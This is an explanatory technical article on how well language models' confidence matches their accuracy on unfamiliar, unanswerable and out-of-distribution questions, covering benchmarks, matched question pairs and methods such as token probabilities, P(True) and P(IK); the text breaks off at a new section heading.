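# Calibration of language models' confidence on unfamiliar and unknown questions

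## Confidence, calibration and questions a model cannot answer

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools use these models, and people ask them about almost any subject, including some that the training text barely covered. Confidence is the probability that a model, or a method applied to it, assigns to the model's answer being correct. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, about 700 are correct.

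When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of those days. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this classic example from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. A forecaster who is well calibrated in London may be badly calibrated after moving to the Sahara. Language models raise the same problem, since people can ask questions very different from those used to check the model's confidence.

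### From logits to probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Given the text "The capital of Rwanda is", a model with a toy vocabulary of three tokens might assign logits of 3 to Kigali, 1 to Nairobi and 0 to Kampala. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Logits of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A high probability therefore means only that a token scored well above the others, and that token may still be wrong.

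During training, developers run the network over real text and adjust its weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For each token, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that followed. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17, if the text continues with "Kigali", and 2.17 if it continues with "Nairobi".

This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which pushes probabilities towards real frequencies. If a phrase continues one way in 70% of its appearances and another way in the remaining 30%, a network that gives the common continuation a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.76. At 50% the average loss is 0.69, and at 70% it is 0.61, the lowest possible. Kalai and colleagues generalize this argument. They consider all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability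 for the group differs from the group's real share of text, multiplying those probabilities by some common factor and renormalizing will lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. They conclude that this kind of training should leave only a small mismatch, though they note that a check at one threshold is weaker than measures such as expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over many groups of answers.

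A survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, cites work in which training with cross-entropy loss led to overconfidence. This is probably compatible with the argument that cross-entropy produces good calibration, because that argument concerns the whole distribution of text. A network trained many times on a small set of examples can keep lowering its loss by pushing its probabilities on those examples towards 100%, regardless of its accuracy on new ones.

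A model with only this next-token training is a base model. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or earn rewards, which produces a post-trained model, the kind most people use. This extra training can change calibration considerably. Plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reviewed the technical reports of later releases, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics.

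### Calibration on one set of questions and not on another

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The probability on the left is a frequency, so it depends on which set of questions is counted. For example, a model might attach 70% confidence to each of 200 answers, 100 about capital cities and 100 about the birthdays of minor officials. If 90 of the answers about capitals and 50 of the answers about birthdays are right, the model is perfectly calibrated over all 200 questions, with 140 correct answers. A model is overconfident on a set of questions if its average confidence on them exceeds its average accuracy. This model is overconfident on the birthdays and underconfident on the capitals, so a user who asks only about the birthdays does not benefit from its good overall calibration.

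The calibration of real models also depends on the questions they are asked. Yang and colleagues report that when Kadavath and colleagues had models estimate whether their own answers were correct, the estimates were less well calibrated on more complex and out-of-distribution tasks. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the questions.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. As Hu and colleagues point out, a calibrated model will be wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Calibration doesn't ensure that confidence helps identify mistakes, either. A model that is right on half of its questions and gives every answer 50% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure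 discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

Calibration has a different meaning in the theory of hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated if the probability it gives to certain groups of text matches the share of those groups in the training distribution. They describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, and by their theorem it must be miscalibrated, because its output looks nothing like the training text. If calibration instead means that confidence matches accuracy, the same program is perfectly calibrated, because it is certain of every answer it gives and always right. Here, "I don't know" counts as an abstention rather than a wrong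 answer.

### Acting on confidence

People and software use confidence to decide what to do with an answer. A hospital might send a model's answers straight to staff when confidence is at least 90% and send the rest to a specialist. If the model is calibrated on the questions that staff ask, at most about one in ten of the unreviewed answers is wrong. But on a new kind of case, the model might be right only half the time at the same 90% confidence, and the rule would still send all of those answers to staff without review.

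The problem is worse in long tasks. AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, must repeatedly choose between answering from memory, searching, using a tool and asking a person. Hu and colleagues warn that one badly judged step affects the steps after it. If an agent's estimated success rate is 95% on each of ten independent steps, it should expect to complete all ten in about 60% of attempts. If the true rate per step is 85%, it will complete them all in about 20%.

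Errors on unfamiliar questions are the hardest to catch, because the person who asks usually cannot check the answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and nothing in their wording indicated this. Research cited by Hu and colleagues found that users consistently overestimate a model's accuracy when they cannot see its internal uncertainty.

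### Unusual, unlearned, unanswerable and open-ended questions

"Unfamiliar" can mean several things, and each calls for a different level of confidence.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distion than the data used to train the model or its confidence method. An OOD question can be easy or hard. For example, "Wjat is teh captial of Rwnada?" looks odd but is easy to answer. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added single-character typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. With typos in three quarters of the words, GPT-4o mini still answered 68.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.1% without typos, so most questions remained answerable. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was affected more, with its accuracy falling from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of the words had typos. If a model's confidence stayed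 the same while its accuracy fell, it would become overconfident.

A question can also look ordinary but ask for a fact that the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, in July, June and January; the real one is in autumn. Questions about birthdays are common, so a test for strange wording would not have flagged this one. Whether a model answers such questions correctly depends on how often the training text repeats the fact. In the 2026 paper, the same team contrasts birthdays, many of which appear once or never, with country capitals, which appear often and which models rarely get wrong. Facts also go out of date. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain after he had moved to Inter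 Miami.

Here, an unknown question is one whose answer the model has not learned and cannot work out, or one that has no knowable answer. A model can sometimes work out an answer it has not learned. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is phrased. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as missing from a model only if no phrasing of the question produces it, and puts facts that only some phrasings produce in a separate class. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

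There are other questions that no one can answer. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) lists questions about future events, unresolved problems in science or history, and questions that rest on a false premise. The dataset study *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) sorted 100 unanswerable questions into five groups, including philosophical questions and purely subjective ones. Only some of these questions are useful for measuring calibration. Researchers can check a forecast about next year's election after the election, and a confidence of 60% may turn out to be well judged. For a fair coin, the right confidence in "heads" is 50%, and more training would not improve on it. But a question about the meaning of life will never have an answer key, so researchers can record whether the model abstains but cannot measure what share of its answers was right.

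Many questions have more than one acceptable answer. A model asked for a prime number below ten may give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 25% each, but its confidence in whichever it picks should be close to 100%. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option exam question also gives each option a probability of 25%, and its confidence should be 25%. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish confidence, which concerns one particular answer, from uncertainty, which describes how widely a model's probabilities spread over all possible answers. Even a single correct answer can be worded in several ways, which splits its probability among the wordings. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali".

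### What counts as out-of-distribution

The meaning of out-of-distribution (OOD) is fairly clear for a small image classifier. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) strictly defines OOD data as data that belong to none of the classes used in training. If a network has learned to sort photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, then a photograph of a teapot is OOD, and anyone with the list of classes can see that it is. The network still has to spread 100% of its probability over the ten classes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that softmax compares the known classes only with one another, so its output may not reflect that the input belongs to none of them, and one accidentally large logit is enough to produce a confident answer. Because OOD inputs are easy to identify for small classifiers, these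 networks are convenient for experiments on OOD confidence, including those on noise pretraining, in which a network trains briefly on random inputs with random labels before training on real data.

Zhao also proves a limit that applies to any model. Two worlds can agree on every training example but have opposite correct answers for a set of inputs that occur only in use. A learner with only the training data produces the same predictor in both worlds, so it makes errors on the set in at least one of them. The argument also applies to confidence. On yes-or-no questions, the predictor's accuracies on the set in the two worlds add up to 100%, so average confidence above 50% is overconfidence in at least one world. Any guarantee for unfamiliar questions therefore requires an assumption about how they relate to the training questions.

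It is hard to say which questions are new to a model trained on much of the web. The training data are enormous, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial developers often do not disclose their sources, which makes it harder to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Nobody has a good model of the distribution of natural language, whereas a classifier has a list of classes. This is one reason *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) calls the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) less clear-cut for text than elsewhere in machine learning. Zhao would also count the prompt's format and the scoring rule as part of the distribution. On that view, a question can be familiar as multiple choice but unfamiliar when it asks for a free-form reply.

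Vision research has the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C* that recent image models score close to the maximum on older OOD tests, and that nobody can tell whether the models generalize better or were trained on the distortions used in the tests. They therefore designed six new distortions meant to be unusual even in web-scale data. Suresh and colleagues instead controlled the training data. They trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos, so a misspelled word was OOD almost by construction. They also gave large commercial models MMLU questions filled with typos, but those questions cannot be assumed to be OOD, because the web is full of misspellings.

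## Choosing questions the model does not know

Because it is hard to tell which questions are new to a language model, researchers write or select questions that the model probably cannot answer. They do this in several ways, and the model's right level of confidence depends on the method.

| Kind of question | Example | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person or place | In what year was the Danish physicist Niels Torv born? (He never existed.) | Near 0% for any year |
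| Event after the training cutoff | Who won an election held a month after the model's training text ends? | That of a good forecaster |
| Rare fact | In what year was a certain minor official born? | The model's real accuracy on such facts, usually low but above 0% |
| No knowable answer | Is it better to be kind or honest? | None that anyone can check; the model should abstain or explain |
| False premise | When did Rwanda host the Olympics? | Near 0% for any date, high for a correction |
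| New subject or language | A history question in Arabic, after tuning on science questions in English | The accuracy on the new questions |
| Random tokens | A string drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens | 0.002% for any next token |

If a multiple-choice question has four options and the model has no information about the answer, its confidence should be 25%. It is hard to write options that don't hint at the answer. Strong models guessed right far more than a quarter of the time on the supposedly unknowable questions that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote for *ConfidenceBench*.

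### Invented people, places and terms

Every specific answer about an invented person is wrong, so accuracy is zero and a model's average confidence equals its overconfidence. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They asked six widely used open models about them and counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 33.4% for questions about what a concept meant and 16.2% for questions about whether it existed. The rate ranged across models from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

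A test of whether a model knows its limits needs questions the model knows the answers to, as well as questions about invented names. A model that gave 0% confidence to everything would get a perfect score on the invented names. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

Invented names can also contain real terms. One generated term, "urodynamic carotid stenosis", includes carotid stenosis, a real narrowing of an artery in the neck. The benchmark counts a reply that explains the real part as a hallucination, even though the reply is not entirely made up. Fictional characters need their own category, because "Where does Sherlock Holmes live?" has a well-known answer. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) separates 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 made-up entities, and uses a web search for each made-up one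 to confirm that nothing matches it.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model's training text can't include the outcome of an event that happened after the text was collected, but the model may still predict it correctly. Suppose the text ends in December and someone asks the model in June to name the heads of 100 companies. If ten have changed, the old names are still right for the other 90 companies, so 90% confidence in each of the 100 old names is well calibrated.

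The choice of questions can easily spoil this kind of test. If researchers keep only the ten companies whose head has changed, the same model appears to be 90% confident and always wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar criterion to questions from the FreshQA dataset, counting a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest training cutoff. That is reasonable for testing whether models warn that their information may be old. A calibration test should also include the answers that stayed the same, ideally by fixing the list of questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The questions also become unsuitable for later models, whose training data will include the answers.

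### Rare facts

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, the standard older test of rare facts. It contains about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each fact links a subject to an answer through one of 16 relationships, such as occupation or director, and a fixed template turns the fact into a question. The subject's monthly Wikipedia page views roughly measure how often the web discusses it. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. The smaller GPT-Neo 20B answered 25% and 16% correctly, so the larger model's advantage was mostly on popular subjects.

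Some of these correct answers were guesses. Models can often infer a nationality from a name, and they often answer "red" when asked for the color of something. If such guesses are right 60% of the time, 60% confidence in them is calibrated, even though the model never learned the facts. A question about a rare subject is therefore not always an unknown question.

A much larger successor, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, November 2026), tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, using one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts with the most-viewed subjects, the unknown share was at least 58% for every model. Size helped only a little, with the share of facts known in Arabic rising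 from 6.5% for the 12B version of Gemma 4 to 12.9% for the 31B version.

The models mostly lacked the same facts. When Aijaz and colleagues used the facts one model lacked to predict which facts another lacked, 76% to 99% of the predictions were right, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than calling every fact unknown. An existing list of unknown facts is therefore a good starting point for testing a new model, though all these facts concern Arab culture and the pattern may be weaker on other subjects.

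### Questions without an answer and false premises

The SelfAware dataset, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, began with 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora. It keeps the 1,032 that all three annotators judged unanswerable and adds 2,337 answerable questions, similar in meaning to these, from existing datasets. The score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model flags as uncertain with the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable. On samples of 100 questions in 2023, GPT-4 scored 75.5% and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%.

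A model does not necessarily know the answers to the questions that SelfAware labels answerable. SelfAware assumes that a model trained on Wikipedia can answer them, but GPT-4 got only 42.6% right. GPT-4 should have expressed doubt about the ones it got wrong, but doing so would have lowered its score on SelfAware.

*Knowledge of Knowledge* presents the Known-Unknown Questions dataset, for which crowd workers wrote 3,437 questions and explained why each has no definite answer. Besides the future events, unsolved problems and false premises already mentioned, these include controversial, hypothetical and ambiguous questions, such as "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" The dataset pairs them with 3,447 known questions of similar meaning. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 76.2% and the 70B chat version of Llama 2 had 72.1%. These scores measure how well the models recognize the type of question,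 not how well calibrated they are, because most of the questions have no answer key.

False premises are common in the questions people ask. *CREPE* (2023) found them in 25% of questions from online information-seeking forums. *(QA)^2* (Kim, Htut and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" She didn't, so no date is correct, but a model can be very confident in a reply that corrects the mistake. A model that gives a date has failed to correct the false premise, but it may still be able to name who discovered uranium, so its error doesn't show that it lacks that fact.

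AbstentionBench combines many of these types in over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. In 2025 Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all, on one small dataset, to nearly none, on a medical one. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged which replies were abstentions and was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample, so small differences between models may be due to its errors.

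Those models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluates a new training method on a sample of 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable.

### New subjects, new languages and random tokens

When only the subject or language changes, models can still answer many of the questions, and their confidence should match their accuracy on the new set. Language can also affect how often models hedge. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B hedged on 51.5% of the Arabic questions it couldn't answer but on only 5.0% of the English ones, and all five of their models hedged more in Arabic. Test results in one language are therefore weak evidence about abstention in another.

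Grading is a particular problem here because names have several spellings across languages. In a pilot with 200 facts, the number a model appeared to know in English rose from 6 to 30 once the grader accepted alternative forms of the answers. Without that correction, the grader would have undercounted what the model knew and made its confidence look less justified than it was.

Random token strings have no meaning and are easy to make. Researchers also use them to study how untrained transformers behave. But they look nothing like what users type, so a model could be properly uncertain about them and still be overconfident when asked about an invented physicist.

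### Checking that a question is unknown

The most direct way to check whether a model knows a fact is to ask it several times. Aijaz and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, with some randomness. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weakly known if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. When they repeated the procedure for one model on about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weakly known labels did.

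Eight wrong answers to a question don't prove that the right confidence is zero, because a model that is right 10% of the time will get all eight wrong in 43% of cases (0.9⁸). This matters less for a large group of questions, because eight answers to each of 1,000 questions give a good estimate of average accuracy, which can be compared with average confidence. Varying the phrasing of each question also helps. The grader needs checking as well. The one Aijaz and colleagues used misgraded 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones, so the models' accuracy was slightly higher than reported.

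Researchers can search a model's training text if it is public. The open model OLMo-7B, for example, was trained on Dolma, a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. Jung and Gonen searched Dolma for each of their invented concepts, in four styles of capitalization, and discarded any that appeared. Finding no match is good evidence that a name is new to OLMo-7B, though an exact search misses misspellings and translations. It is only indirect evidence that the name is new to a model such as Gemini, whose training text is not public.

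The opposite inference, that a model knows a fact because its training text contains it, is even less safe. Developers of open models routinely train on Wikipedia, yet the five models didn't know most of the facts that Aijaz and colleagues took from its Arabic edition.

Questions about recent events should rely on facts that became public after the model's training text ends. If that text ends in May, a question based on a June article about a merger announced in March is unsuitable, because the model may have seen the earlier news. Developers may also use newer text in later stages of training, so a gap of several months is safer. Web search has to be off, or the model could look up the answers.

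### When the wording gives the answer away

Truly unknown questions can still give misleading results if they look different from the known ones. For example, "Are we alone in the universe?" doesn't sound like a trivia question. A model could learn to hedge on questions of that style and appear well calibrated, while remaining just as confident about ordinary-looking questions it can't answer.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that a model can spot some of SelfAware's unanswerable questions through reading comprehension, without having to know what it knows. For example, SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for any model or person, however much they know about mountains.

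They also measured how well this shortcut works. They ran questions through sBERT, a text model too small to hold many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no information about Llama's internal state, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.83 on a factual dataset called ParaRel. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, reached 0.89 using Llama's activations, only 0.06 higher.

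Much of the shortcut came from the subject of the question, because Llama was good at some subjects and bad at others. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from the classifiers' training data, the text-only score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The probe carried some information about what Llama knew, but much less than its original score suggested.

Something similar may explain a result in *Knowledge of Knowledge*. Fine-tuning on its questions raised the F1 score of Llama 2 13B Chat from 54.5% to 78.8%, above GPT-4's. In a related experiment, a few hundred examples produced an improvement. That is probably enough to teach a model what an unanswerable question sounds like, but too few to teach it what it does and doesn't know across thousands of subjects. The gains carried over to SelfAware, which contains many questions of the same kind.

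These cues can be hard to see. *Knowing the Store* (2026) audited a set of questions for AI agents that consult a stored memory. A classifier trained only on the words of the questions predicted one of the labels with an AUROC of 0.80, while GPT-4.1 mini, given the same questions without labeled examples, did no better than chance. Training a text-only classifier is therefore a better check for cues than reading through the questions. Answers can contain cues too. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

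Probes don't always depend on wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to detect which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points. This was a different task, but it suggests that researchers should test each dataset for reliance on wording rather than assume it.

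Even perfect calibration would not show that a model's confidence reflects its answer rather than the question's difficulty. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions whose difficulty varied evenly from trivial to impossible, and a confidence score that depended only on difficulty. The score was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score is useful when difficulty is easy to judge from the question, but it fails when a hard question looks easy.

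### Matched pairs

The usual remedy is to build pairs of questions that are as similar as possible, with one known and one unknown. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses mathematical questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. A good partner would be cot(−450°), which uses the same digits and equals 0. The paper also uses 800 pairs of questions about shared passages, where the passage answers only one question in each pair. A model may know the other answer from memory, so a question the passage doesn't answer is not necessarily unknown to the model.

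Pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions are better when the two versions differ only slightly. AbstentionBench makes mathematics problems unanswerable by removing everything before the final question, which also makes them much shorter, so length alone could reveal which problems are unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes only one example from a language puzzle. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model swap the name in a question, or drop a detail such as the year, without changing any other words.

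To make a pair of factual questions, a researcher might start with "In what year was the Danish physicist Niels Bohr born?" If the model answers 1885 in all eight samples, the fact is known. The researcher then changes only the surname to get "In what year was the Danish physicist Niels Torv born?" Before using the new name, the researcher searches the web and any available training text to make sure no such physicist exists.

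Suppose the model answers the first question with 1885 at 99% confidence and the second with 1921 at 60%. The questions have the same subject, length and grammar, so the drop of 39 points must come from the name. But the right confidence in 1921 is close to zero, so the model is still overconfident by about 60 points.

One pair of questions is weak evidence, and a set of pairs can contain a new shortcut. For example, if the invented surnames are all slightly odd, a classifier can learn to recognize them. Researchers can check for this by training a text-only classifier on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest. If there is no shortcut, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. They can also add a third question about a real but obscure physicist, for which the right confidence is low but not zero.

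Putting the same question to two models gives the closest match between known and unknown questions. Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different families often know different rare facts. Both models in a pair knew only 16% to 61% of the facts that at least one of them knew. If one model answers a question correctly eight times out of eight and another never does, the question is known to the first and unknown to the second. A method that tracks knowledge should give high confidence for the first model and low confidence for the second, while a method that uses only the question will give the same confidence for both. Invented names can't be used for this comparison, since no model knows anything about them. *Knowing the Store* applies the same idea to agents by keeping the question fixed and changing what is in the memory.

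## Getting a confidence out of the model

A language model outputs text and token probabilities, but neither is a measure of its confidence in an answer, so researchers have to construct one. Some methods need only text, which any chatbot user can see. Others need token probabilities, which some developers withhold, or the network's internal activations, which outsiders can read only if the developer releases the weights.

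The table shows seven methods applied to a question about the invented physicist from the matched pairs: "In what year was the Danish physicist Niels Torv born?" The model answers 1921. The results in the last column are made up for illustration, but one model could produce all of them.

| Method | Access | Extra work per question | Result for "1921" (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | Token probabilities | None | 60% |
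| P(True) | Token probabilities | A second run of the model | 55% |
| P(IK) | Weights and labeled questions, for training | One run over the question | 15% |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | A few tokens | 85% |
| Agreement among samples | Text | Ten more answers, and comparing their meanings | 60% agree; semantic entropy 1.09 |
| Classifier on activations | Activations and labeled answers | Almost none | 10% |
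| Probability of the question text | Token probabilities for the prompt | One run over the question | Perplexity 24 (22 for Niels Bohr) |

No year is a correct answer, so this model is overconfident by 85 points when its confidence is measured with one method and by 10 points with another. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore has to specify the method as well as the questions.

### Probability of the answer tokens

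The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | question) = ∏ᵢ P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

If the model splits 1921 into "19" and "21" and gives them probabilities of 96% and 62.5%, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 60%. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so getting them takes no extra computation, but they are not always public. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 confidence methods, could test GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with methods that use only the generated text.

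Long answers have low probabilities because more token probabilities go into the product. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean over tokens, which here is 77%. This makes long and short answers easier to compare, but 77% is not the probability that the model gives this answer. The reciprocal of the geometric mean is the perplexity, so low perplexity means likely text.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on how the answer is worded. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked a model to describe someone who had practiced for months before a driving test. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 4% when it was worded as "devoted" and 94% as "dedicated". Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of an answer improved calibration, though the models of that time were poorly calibrated to begin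 with.

On an unknown question, token probability measures how typical an answer is. A model with no information about Torv may spread its probability over many birth years, which gives low confidence. But if someone asks where he studied, it may put most of its probability on Copenhagen, because many Danish physicists studied there. A reasoning model's final answer often repeats a conclusion from its reasoning, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning was a guess.

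### When the format looks like doubt

Wording can affect the measured confidence even on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter, because a base model may not begin its reply with a letter. Suppose it gives the letters A to D probabilities of 2%, 16%, 1% and 1%, and the other 80% goes to openings such as "The answer is". The 16% for B looks like low confidence, but B has 80% of the probability given to the four letters.

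He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, call this format preference and separate it from the choice of answer:

P(answer) = P(answer | format) × P(format)

If a model is 80% confident in an answer but only 20% likely to reply with a letter, that answer's letter gets a probability of 16%. In tests of Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks, the models put little probability on the letters when the prompt had no examples, so they appeared underconfident. With five worked examples showing the format, their confidence was well calibrated. Writing the options as "(A)" instead of "A" also helped, because most of the uncertainty about format then falls on the opening bracket rather than the letter.

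Post-trained versions of the same models readily began their answers with a letter, and were overconfident with or without examples. Comparing raw letter probabilities without examples would therefore exaggerate how much post-training raised confidence in the answers. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the letters removes the effect of format, but it also forces the options' probabilities to add up to 100%, even if all the options are wrong.

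### Asking whether an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" so that models could reject all the others. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. They had more success asking about one answer at a time, which led to a measure they called P(True).

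The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question, presents that answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) says the method's big drawback is that the model has to be run a second time.

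In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated with a bare prompt, usually staying close to 50%, but reasonably calibrated with 20 worked examples in the prompt. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, at least when answers were short. If the answer being judged is 1921 and other attempts gave 1912 and 1934, the prompt contains some evidence that the model was guessing.

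The worked examples came from the same test as the questions, and unfamiliar questions may have no such examples. The model also judges an answer using the same information it used to produce it. If it has no information about Torv, it cannot check the answer 1921. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge small models' answers more easily than large models' answers, which suggests that plausible mistakes are the hardest to catch.

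### Predicting whether the model will know

The same paper introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, they included the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the ideal output was 67%.

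The test of P(IK) on unfamiliar tasks used two versions, one trained on trivia only and the other on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better).

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
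|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia separated known from unknown questions better in arithmetic than in trivia, but its Brier score was worse in arithmetic because it gave the questions the wrong probabilities. On story completion, it gave low scores to almost everything. Most of its errors on new tasks were underconfidence, but the version with broader training was overconfident on GSM8K. It is therefore hard to predict even whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident on a new task.

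P(IK) responds to new information. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only it got right, and 40.8% on those that only the other got right. The gap is small, so P(IK) probably reflected mostly how hard the questions were in general.

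A faster version asks the model whether it can answer the question and uses the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tried this on three models and found average AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.61. Combining this probability across several layers and tokens raised the best average to 0.67. The combined method took 0.3 seconds per mathematics problem, compared with 22 seconds for P(True) and 152 for semantic entropy, because the model didn't have to write out an answer.

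### Asking for a number

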